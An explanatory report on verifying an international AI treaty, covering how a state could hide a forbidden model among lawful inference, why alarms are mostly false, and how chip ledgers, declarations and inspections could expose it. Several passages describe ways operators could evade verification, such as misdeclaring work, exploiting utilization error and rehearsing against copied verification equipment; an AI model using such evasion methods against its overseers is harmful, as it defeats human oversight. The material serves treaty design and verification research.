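# Telling covert AI use apart from permitted AI use under a treaty

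## What covert AI use is and where it could be hidden

Covert AI use is the secret operation of a model that a treaty forbids or requires its owner to declare. An international treaty on advanced AI would probably forbid only some models. Companies would still sell chatbots and coding assistants, ministries would still use models for paperwork and logistics, and the data centers that run them would stay on. Verification specialists disagree about whether this lawful activity would hide covert use.

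A state could sign the treaty while already holding a forbidden model. It might have trained the model before the treaty took force, spread the training over sites unknown to inspectors, or stolen a finished copy from a foreign laboratory. If nobody outside noticed at the time, inspectors can no longer catch the training or theft in progress. The state could then copy the model, which is a large file, to a data center where several thousand chips already run AI that answers questions for a tax authority and a few hundred companies. There the model might write intrusion software or run a propaganda campaign, while the building looks much the same from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research as deployments that a check of public AI products would miss.

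The secret model in this example is a covert model, and the work of the tax authority and the companies is permitted use. The background is everything permitted use produces that resembles the traces of a covert model, such as power draw, network traffic and machine-written text.

### Why training is easier to watch than use

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Training is the computation that sets the weights by processing a very large body of data and adjusting them slightly after each batch. Inference is the running of the finished model. The chips combine a request with the weights and produce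 an answer piece by piece, without changing the weights. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run inference without repeating the training.

Engineers measure both kinds of work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The work runs on AI chips, which are processors that do many multiplications at once. The usual chip for comparison is the H100, made by the US company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A data center supplies the chips with power, cooling and network links, and 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts around the clock.

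In a large training run, every chip computes corrections to the same set of weights, and the chips normally have to pool those corrections before the next step can begin, so thousands of chips have to stay connected by very fast links, usually for months. In inference, each copy of the model runs on its own small group of chips, handles its own requests, and does not need to exchange anything with other copies. An operator can therefore run copies wherever it has chips. Because customers send requests all day, some inference is always running.

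*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a safeguard based on training needing more bandwidth between chips than inference does. For example, 128 chips could be tightly linked to one another, with the connection out of the group throttled so that text could pass but training updates could not pass fast enough to be useful. Such a group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. It could also serve a covert model, which needs no more outside bandwidth than a lawful one. Power monitoring has a similar limit. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter outside the chips could detect synchronous training, in which chips work in step, inside a workload declared as inference. Using a covert model is also inference, so the meter would have no such difference to detect.

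Training is concentrated partly because developers are unregulated. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to sit in a few big data centers as long as they are allowed, but expect a violator of a ban to spread a run over many small sites. Even so, they consider monitoring inference a hard task in its own right, because the verifier must know of every copy of the model. Their most promising solution is to secure the weights so that they cannot leave one data center, then watch that data center closely. This requires the verifier to know where the weights are, which it does not know for a covert model.

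Most proposals therefore focus on training. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, from satellite images to inspections. These targets do not include a forbidden model running in an authorized data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four. All four prohibit training above a certain amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four also cap processing speed, which would affect running models as well as training them. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest training limit and expressly allows current AI to stay in use. Existing law has a similar focus. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as governance of training,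 because the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) both tie requirements to the computation used to train a model.

Part of the reason is that the size of a training run is a rough proxy for danger and is comparatively easy to check. A limit on training is also less intrusive, because a regulator only has to notice that a large run is under way. If it counted all computation, it would have to learn what the computation was for, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, partly because covering smaller ones would mean inspecting modest clusters and even consumer hardware. Politics also matters, because the benefits of AI come from lawful use, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect a regime that lets permitted work continue to attract more support than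 one that shuts the machines down.

Training compute has become a weaker proxy for a model's ability, though, because developers can now draw more ability out of a finished model by letting it reason longer or by sampling many answers, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a legal threshold might, with enough computation per question, perform like one trained above it. One fix it considers is a lower threshold for models whose later training lets them exploit heavy inference. Without such a fix, a state could take a permitted model and secretly give it far more computation than other users do. Nobody would have trained anything unlawfully, so a treaty that defines forbidden models by training compute alone would not cover this case. The state would need more chips, however, and chips are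 what a verifier can most easily count.

### Three ways to hide the work

Verification proposals generally assume an operator, which runs the chips, and a verifier, which checks the operator's conduct. The operator submits declarations that report the chips it owns or the work they did, preferably in a form that protects its secrets. A covert model can go undetected under such a system in three ways.

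- Undeclared work on declared chips: the verifier knows of the chips, but the covert model's computation appears in no report.
- Misdeclared work on declared chips: the computation appears in the report under a false description, for instance as the output of a permitted model.
- Work on undeclared chips: the verifier does not know of the chips, and the covert model's output mixes with lawful output once it leaves them.

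The division matches three of the four subgoals in Baker and colleagues' framework. The remaining subgoal involves no hiding, because the operator reports the violation honestly and hopes the verifier doesn't read the report carefully.

An invented example shows how undeclared work differs from misdeclared work. An operator declares 10,000 chips, which offer 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It reports 5 million hours of lawful inference and calls the rest idle, but the covert model uses 1 million of the supposedly idle hours, equivalent to about 1,400 chips running day and night. This work is undeclared because the operator leaves it out of the total hours it reports using. A verifier able to measure how hard the chips worked would find hours missing from the operator's report. The smallest amount of undeclared work it could detect depends on the measurement. Baker and colleagues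 doubt that power meters and similar sensors would reliably detect small deployments, which could fall within the margin of error.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the verifier takes a timestamped fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data center, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The scheme does not check whether the declared work obeys the rules or search for undeclared chips.

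The same operator could also report 6 million hours but list the covert million as a permitted model's work for the tax authority. The total would be correct, so even a perfect measurement of how busy the chips were would find nothing wrong. The verifier would have to test the description by asking whether the named model, given the recorded inputs, would have produced the recorded outputs. The operator could also describe the covert work as something other than AI, since the same chips can run scientific simulations. Baker and colleagues treat declarations of non-AI work as something a verifier may have to check separately. Trying out the operator's public product is a weak substitute for these checks because the covert model may not be available to the public. A dishonest operator might also recognize a tester by their questions or internet address and answer from the permitted model, although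 Baker and colleagues add that such recognition may be difficult.

Covert AI use could also run on undeclared chips. Using counts by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could contain at most that many chips, but the figure is not evidence that one exists, since a chip with an unknown owner may sit in an ordinary company's server room.

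It is also easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. The large facilities that Epoch AI has catalogued hold only 15 percent of the world's stock, though it looked only for large ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier of satellite images that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They warn that their 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on this single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

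Controls on new chips would not be enough to prevent covert AI use, because a state could hide chips it already owned when the treaty took effect. If the verifier cannot find the building that houses them, it can only look for the text and code the covert model sends out, which are mixed with the lawful output of other models.

An operator who wants to escape notice will choose whichever of the three ways carries the least risk. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, so excellent checks on declared chips add little if undeclared chips are easy to hide. They also note that a regime can be weaker than its weakest part, because an operator can split the work between unreported hours and unreported chips and keep each portion below the size that the relevant check would detect. To counter this, they suggest setting the threshold for each check at,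 for example, half the size of the violation that the treaty is meant to catch.

### Where diplomacy stands

No such treaty exists. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for tools to pace AI development. In late September, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue was expected to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither would require a state to declare any chips or models.

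The US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and that Donald Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Days before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centers abroad. Those limits are unilateral, but a treaty would also have to deal with operators using chips outside their own territory.

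United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, ended in Geneva on November 21. Countries agreed to continue the talks until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so any one country can block a text, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Companies have moved somewhat further, though only within the United States. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the start of his company's next large training run by at least six weeks and asked for federal legislation with mandatory audits. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far an AI system may surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have until December 31 to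 hire an outside auditor. Trump and Xi Jinping are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

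## The view that permitted use hides a covert model

A treaty that came out of such talks would take force when lawful AI use is already widespread. One view holds that this alone could defeat the treaty, because the signs that used to point to a secret AI project now point to ordinary business. A clue helps an inspector only if innocent parties rarely produce it. When few organizations had any reason to buy thousands of AI chips, a ministry that did so stood out. Now banks, search companies and the ministry itself all have ordinary reasons to buy them.

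The arguments for this view come mostly from researchers who want verification to work and list the difficulties in order to design around them. None of them concludes that a covert model would be undetectable, but together these difficulties make a strong case that the ordinary signs of AI activity no longer help much in detecting one.

### Computation

Heavy, steady use of AI chips was once a clue to covert AI use, but the volume of lawful work has made it a weak one. Engineers measure that work in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. China's daily total rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion by March 2026, according to official figures relayed by TechNode (2026). CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports the total for 2025 as 21.1 quadrillion.

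According to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, pass through the interfaces that software uses to call Google's own models (O'Shei, 2026, *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*). A year earlier, the figure in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) was seven billion a minute. O'Shei believes the new figure includes traffic from Google's own search engine and office software, but Alphabet described the older one as "direct API use", which suggests otherwise. Either way, this one company's reported traffic is lawful and has more than quadrupled.

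The pattern of work has also changed. TechNode links the growth in China to agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, so one instruction from a person can trigger many calls to a model. Long runs of automated requests might once have looked odd, but normal customers now produce them. Zheng Weimin of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told Global Times (2026) that the industry is turning from a "model training factory" into a "token production factory".

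A treaty might include a whitelist, under which nobody may run a model that is not on an approved list, or a ban on certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that a verifier faced with a large volume of AI use could learn little about whether a state keeps such rules from the total computation spent on training a model, or from the split between training and inference.

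An operator can run a covert model without changing its training total or its split between training and inference. Suppose it spends 20 percent of its computation on training and 80 percent on inference, then replaces the permitted model with a covert one on a tenth of its inference chips. The split is still 20 to 80, and the training total doesn't change either, because the operator trained the covert model before the treaty or stole it. Both numbers would be accurate. Baker and colleagues add that the split is getting harder to interpret even for training, since developers increasingly use one model to write training material for another. That writing counts as inference, although it is part of making a new model.

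Cankaya gives no measurements for this claim and publishes the draft hoping that experts will correct it. The claim hardly needs measurements for a state that already holds the weights. It would be too strong for a state that still had to train a model, because that state's training share would rise unless it hid the work.

The draft treats running an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect, since even the weights are lawful. Cankaya reasons that a system able to catch this could also catch an unapproved model. A covert model is therefore easier to detect, but only for a verifier that can examine individual pieces of work and not just totals.

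Examining individual pieces of work is a large task. Scher and Thiergart require both knowing of every running copy and applying the agreed oversight to each one. A check on training can stop once too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a large run, but with inference a single overlooked copy may be the whole violation. Scher and Thiergart consider restricting nearly all the world's AI chips to running only approved models. In 2024 they estimated that developing the means to do this would take two to six years, and they thought it would probably still fail if the model could run on consumer hardware.

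Measurement error can also hide small deployments. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. A verifier who knows only that a chip was switched on and busy therefore has to assume a rate to estimate how much arithmetic it did.

Suppose an operator's chips were active for 5 million hours in a month. If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization but an honest operator achieves only 40, the declared arithmetic accounts for 4 million hours, and the operator would wrongly appear to be hiding the other million. If the verifier assumes 40 percent but a skilled cheat achieves 50, the cheat can finish the expected arithmetic in 4 million hours and use the remaining million for a covert model. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume efficient use and help honest operators reach it,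 but they expect significant error to remain.

Because of that error, they do not trust power meters and similar sensors to find small deployments. They also note that a deployment's size matters relative to all AI computation, so larger covert deployments could be hidden as lawful use grows. One percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count is about 200,000 chips. Over that many chips, errors that differ from site to site would partly cancel, but an error shared by every site would not. Their doubt also concerns deployments smaller than those Baker and colleagues set out to catch, so it does not show that a large covert deployment would go undetected.

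### Facilities

A covert model that shares declared chips with lawful work needs no building of its own, so power lines, construction sites and chip orders cannot reveal it. A state that preferred a separate site would also have many ways to hide it.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and judge that too small to be a useful clue. They cite a 2023 estimate, now well out of date, of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. A state could also use generators that outsiders already expect it to keep secret. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly supply even hundreds of megawatts, though not easily.

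Such a site would use a tiny share of the power that goes to AI computing. If every chip in Epoch AI's count drew as much power as those H100s, the world's stock would need about 24 gigawatts, or around 210 terawatt-hours over a year of constant running. The hidden site would use one part in 4,000 of that. This is a crude comparison, since chips differ widely in power draw and some sit idle. Non-AI computing adds further cover. A 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate, also cited by Scher and Thiergart, put its share of data-center electricity above 80 percent, though AI's share has probably grown since then.

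Construction has lost value as a clue for much the same reason. AI data centers use an unusual amount of power for their size, and the large ones often have their own electrical substation or stand next to a power plant. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator can avoid this signature by spreading its chips over many sites. If it does not, its substation will look like those of nearby commercial data centers.

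Chip purchases and rentals are also rising nearly everywhere. Google's cloud revenue grew 82 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed the growth to demand for AI infrastructure and services. O'Shei gives 103 percent growth in October. A ministry that doubled its spending on computing would be keeping pace with the market.

The argument from facilities is the weakest part of the case. Scher and Thiergart use the same facts about buildings and power to argue that verifiers should follow the chips, because fewer than 20 factories make them. A building full of AI chips may look like any other building, but its chips came from one of those factories. The facilities argument therefore works best for chips that left the factory before anyone kept track, or for declared chips that the operator misuses.

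### Output

Fluent text in bulk, or intrusion software written in minutes, still implies that somebody used a capable model, but that model may now be one that anyone can rent. An investigator who establishes that a model wrote a piece of propaganda has therefore learned very little about whether the model was lawful.

A propaganda operation that produced a billion tokens a day would write about 750 million English words daily, the length of thousands of novels. That would be one part in 140,000 of the 140 trillion tokens that China processed daily in March. Such counts normally include the text that models read as well as the text they write, so the operation's share of written output would be larger, though still minute. Between December and March, daily use in China rose by about 40 trillion tokens, an average of another billion daily tokens every three or four minutes.

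Most lawful output is never published. It goes into office memos, private code and replies to individual customers, so an outside verifier sees only a small part of it. An operator could also have a permitted model rewrite a covert model's drafts before releasing them, so that the published wording would be the permitted model's.

Permitted use hides a covert model less well if that model can do things no permitted model can. A tax memo would not reveal such an ability, but finding many previously unknown software vulnerabilities in a row might. People who expect a covert model's effects to expose it rely on this difference. The volume of lawful AI text does not refute them, though it means machine-written text, which is easier to spot, is no longer a sign of a covert model.

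### Why most alarms would be false

A verifier with a good test for forbidden work would still have trouble because there is so much permitted use. When a test looks for something rare, even a small error rate on the common, innocent cases can produce more false alarms than true detections. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

In a hypothetical group of one million chips, 1,000 do forbidden work. A test flags 99 percent of those chips and wrongly flags 3 percent of the chips doing lawful work. It therefore flags 990 of the 1,000 chips doing forbidden work and 29,970 of the 999,000 doing lawful work. Only about 3 percent of the verifier's 30,960 alarms are real.

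Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result directly:

P(forbidden | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.03) ≈ 0.032

The alarm raises the probability that a given chip does forbidden work from 0.1 percent to 3.2 percent, which is a good reason to look at that chip again but a poor one to accuse a government.

Even a test that caught every forbidden chip would leave the share of alarms that are real near 3 percent, because the false alarms come from the lawful chips. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about half. If the number of lawful chips doubled while the covert operation stayed the same size, the share would fall to 1.6 percent even with the same test. The strongest part of this view is that growth in permitted use makes each alarm less informative, even if the covert operator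 does nothing to hide.

### Repeating the test

The obvious remedy is to test the flagged chips again. This helps greatly if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one test does not make a mistake on the next more likely. Each alarm then multiplies the odds that a chip is doing forbidden work by 33, which is the 99 percent detection rate divided by the 3 percent false alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to slightly better than even after two alarms, and reach about 36 to 1 after three.

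But errors often have lasting causes. A lawful chip may set off the alarm because its site has an unusual cooling system or because its owner runs scientific simulations, and it will set off the alarm again tomorrow. Suppose that 1 percent of lawful chips always set off the alarm for reasons like these, and that chance mistakes on the rest bring the overall false-alarm rate to the same 3 percent. The table compares the two cases for a million chips.

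| Alarms in a row | Forbidden chips still flagged | Lawful chips still flagged, independent errors | Share of alarms that are real | Lawful chips still flagged, 1 percent with a lasting cause | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 990 | 29,970 | 3% | 29,970 | 3% |
| 2 | 980 | 899 | 52% | 10,394 | 9% |
| 3 | 970 | 27 | 97% | 9,998 | 9% |

When some of the errors have a lasting cause, the share of alarms that are real levels off at about 9 percent as the verifier repeats the same test. A second test of a different kind helps more because its errors have different causes. For example, a power reading and an interview with an engineer are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason.

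Missed detections can also have lasting causes, and a covert operator will look for them. Cankaya notes that a state can build a copy of the verification equipment, practice on it in secret, and then use only the methods that worked. A test that catches 99 percent of careless violations might never catch a rehearsed one, however often the verifier repeats the test. Cankaya responds that the operator would have to get past every layer of checks at once, which is much harder than beating one.

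The calculation also treats every chip separately, which a verifier need not do. If 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips ran a covert model, the test would flag about 1,260 chips, compared with about 300 at a wholly lawful site of the same size. The verifier would not know which chips ran the covert model, but it would know which site to inspect. If the same operator instead put only ten covert chips in each site, the test would flag about 310 chips per site rather than 300. Chance alone moves that number by about 17, so each site would look normal.

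So the base-rate problem is serious when covert work is spread thinly and much less serious when it is gathered in one place. How thinly an operator can spread a useful model depends on how many chips each copy needs. The verifier could respond by adding up the alarms from all sites, since chance variation is proportionally smaller in larger totals. In the example, the overall alarm rate would be 3.1 percent instead of 3.0. To detect that difference, the verifier would have to know the normal false-alarm rate to better than a tenth of a percentage point. That would be difficult when lawful work is changing as fast as it did in China this year, where token use grew 40 percent in a quarter.

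### Living with false alarms

Whatever test a treaty used, the parties would have to decide how to respond to its alarms. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even with sparse sampling. At one million checks a day, a 3 percent false-alarm rate would produce 30,000 false alarms daily. Reducing that to about one a month would require a rate of roughly one in 30 million.

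The verifier cannot tell from a mismatch in the records alone whether the cause was a covert model, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya warns that if the verifier treats every fault as a deliberate violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a cautionary example. Cankaya also warns that if the parties get used to dismissing anomalies as malfunctions, a violator can rely on the same excuse.

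Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to unclear findings, from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary shutdown of the operator's chips. The milder responses are easy enough to use often. A shutdown would stop any violation on the declared chips, but it would also cut off lawful customers, and a verifier could not order one on evidence that was wrong 97 times out of 100.

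Cankaya is still hopeful despite these numbers, because a state that cheats secretly has to escape detection every time, while the verifier needs to succeed only once. Verification can deter cheating without catching every instance, as long as the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what the state would lose if caught, exceeds the expected gain. This reasoning holds if the verifier can tell a real detection from the false alarms around it. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on a procedure for tracing each anomaly to either a technical error or malice. Cankaya does not supply this procedure in the draft, but asks readers for one that would draw on the lessons of nuclear, chemical and biological verification and still suit AI.

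## The view that declarations and compute accounting would expose it

When a verifier has to find forbidden work among a great deal of permitted work, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Supporters of compute accounting think a treaty can avoid much of that search. Under their scheme, the operator declares what its chips did, the verifier checks the declarations, and any large block of computation left unexplained is suspect. Similarly, an auditor can find that money is missing without knowing what the thief spent it on.

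Baker and colleagues set out this view most fully, in a working paper for RAND, a US research institute. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and the paper had not yet gone through formal peer review. They argue that if lawful activity accounts for all large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips for several months, no large forbidden use can have taken place. The verifier would not need to know what the covert model can do or what its output looks like. Each confirmed lawful job would also help the verifier, because it uses up some of the chips' time and leaves less for a covert model.

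They chose to count chips after comparing them with the other things an AI developer needs. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean looking into much of the economy. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space. High-end AI chips have comparatively few other uses, and a data center holds thousands of them, so a verifier can track them with less intrusion on everyone else.

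### Four claims to check

The scheme depends on four claims, which Baker and colleagues adapted from the distinction nuclear inspectors make between correct and complete declarations.

1. The declared work is accurate, meaning that the operator really did the training, inference or other computing it reported.
2. The declared work is lawful, meaning that its models, data and code obey the treaty.
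3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. The operator has no large undeclared cluster, whether in one building or spread over many.

If all four claims are true, the operator has not used AI chips on a large scale in breach of the treaty. Misdeclared work would make the first claim false, undeclared work on known chips would make the third false, and work on undeclared chips would make the fourth false.

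The verifier has to check the first and third claims together, since the totals could be correct while the descriptions are false, or the reverse. It could test the descriptions by rerunning random samples of the declared work on chips it trusts.

Baker and colleagues suggest that operators move non-AI work to ordinary processors, or do it with a neural network so that the checks for AI apply. Otherwise the verifier could examine the code, or inspect the work openly if it is not secret. It could also consider whether the claim makes sense for that operator. For example, an AI company that reported using $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations would look suspicious.

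The weakest of the four checks sets the overall chance of detection. Suppose the verifier would catch a false description 80 percent of the time, an openly declared violation 95 percent, undeclared work on known chips 90 percent and a hidden cluster 40 percent. A well-informed violator would build the hidden cluster and face a 40 percent chance of being caught. Raising the 90 percent to 99 would not change that. Adding a second, independent way of finding hidden clusters that also worked 40 percent of the time would raise the chance to 64 percent, because both would fail 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The rule is approximate, since a violator might accept a higher risk elsewhere if a hidden cluster cost too much.

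Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each with a way to check every claim. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

### What the operator would declare

An operator would declare which large clusters it owns and what it did with them. Declarations of use would contain:

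- the weights of its models and the code that trained them;
- the training data, and the inputs and outputs of models in use;
- how hard the chips worked, with some intermediate results that make rerunning easier.

The accounts also need an entry for idle time, since an operator could otherwise pass off any amount of secret work as idle chips.

Ownership is the less sensitive thing to declare. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But few operators would simply hand over model weights and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, or customers' requests, which may contain medical records or classified intelligence.

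One solution is a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that the two sides guard together. The verifier supplies and runs the chips, and the operator controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The operator can load its secrets in full, and the only output might be a single "pass" or "fail".

Another solution is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips. Both sides approve a test program in advance, the chip runs only that program on encrypted data, and a digital signature confirms where the result came from. The UK AI Security Institute has tried versions of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a hostile state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD.

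Customer data needs further protection because the operator would have to keep it long enough for a check. Storing it costs roughly 0.01 percent as much as running a large model on the same data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or letting large customers hold their own records. The operator could also give the verifier a short fingerprint of each record and store only the records the verifier picks at random. Small customers might only confirm that their use was lawful, but they may not notice if a smaller model than promised answered them. An operator could then overstate how much computing their requests took and use the difference elsewhere.

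Cloud companies, which rent out computing, already hold some of this information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware and counts billing records among those ready for use now. These records show chip-hours, chip types and network traffic, but they omit chips that an organization runs for itself. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore recommends that cloud companies pool information, and suggests that audits could cover only customers in high-risk countries that use more than a set number of chip-hours.

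### A ledger for 100,000 chips

In a hypothetical example, an operator owns 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. The operator's declarations account for 95 percent of those chip-hours.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) | Chips running day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | 72.0 | 100,000 |
| Training a permitted model | 18.0 | 25,000 |
| Inference for companies and ministries | 36.0 | 50,000 |
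| Scientific simulation | 3.6 | 5,000 |
| Switched off | 10.8 | 15,000 |
| Unexplained | 3.6 | 5,000 |

The unexplained 5 percent equals 5,000 chips running continuously. If the gap lasted several months, it would be about the size that Baker and colleagues call large-scale. It might come from a covert model, or from failed jobs and a poor estimate of how long the lawful work took.

A declaration that chips are switched off is probably the easiest entry to confirm, because a chip without power does no work. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, if inspectors could not establish that chips were doing permitted work, the operator would have to turn them off, and inspectors or approved devices would check that they stayed off.

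The large inference entry is harder, because the operator's records show what the models computed and the verifier has to convert that into time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the usual formula:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Baker and colleagues turn the formula around to find how many chip-hours the declared work explains:

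Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

Suppose the operator proves that its inference took 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each chip could do at most 2 × 10¹⁵ per second, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At 50 percent utilization, the work would take about 36 million chip-hours. If the operator had secretly reached 55 percent, it would have needed only about 33 million. A verifier who assumed 50 percent would credit it with about 3.3 million chip-hours it had not used for inference, enough to run about 4,600 chips all month. This five-point error in utilization would hide nearly as many chip-hours as the table lists as unexplained, and the hidden hours would not appear in that line.

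Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check the conversion. The verifier could estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power draw and energy efficiency. It could also compare each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a version of this second method that needs no examples of forbidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a third check, which compares declared work with recorded traffic.

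The percentage error a verifier can tolerate shrinks as operators grow. To keep unexplained compute below 2,000 chips, the accounts could be off by 20 percent for an operator with 10,000 chips, 2 percent for one with 100,000, and 0.2 percent for one with a million. So growth in lawful use makes covert use easier to hide, even under this scheme.

Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips suit a treaty that tolerates a small undeclared fraction. They expect tolerating it to be easier in a treaty's early years, because the computing needed for a given ability falls over time while the supply of chips grows. A treaty could also set its threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips, which would make 5,000 unexplained ones matter much less. But a threshold that high might later miss models close to the most capable ones.

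### Chips outside the ledger

The ledger covers only chips the verifier knows about. The usual proposal for finding the rest is a register that tracks each AI chip from factory to destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven included some form of location register, and seven included on-site inspectors. They think a register could work for new chips because so few companies make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. If the register recorded every new chip, the verifier would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the treaty took effect.

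Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately if states allowed access. Inspectors would visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Later, the time a chip takes to answer messages from servers in known places might show where it is. That would reduce the need for visits, but it fails if somebody extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself.

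Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose an operator registers 100,000 chips but has moved 5,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors check 60 chips at random, the chance that all 60 are at their registered location is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so they would detect the move about 95 percent of the time. If only 1,000 chips were missing, they would need to check about 300 for the same chance of detection. This works only if the operator can neither move chips back before the visit nor fake their identities, so Baker and colleagues add video cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Inspectors could also examine a data center during construction to check for hidden rooms.

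Chips sold before the register existed are a harder problem, though public knowledge of where they are has improved. Using 2025 data, Koopmanschap and Barten could place 15 percent of the world's chips in known large facilities. In the *Methodology* for its database of data centers, Epoch AI estimates that the listed sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The two percentages measure slightly different things. Most of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary sites that nobody has listed, since the database mainly covers large facilities that opened in 2024 or later.

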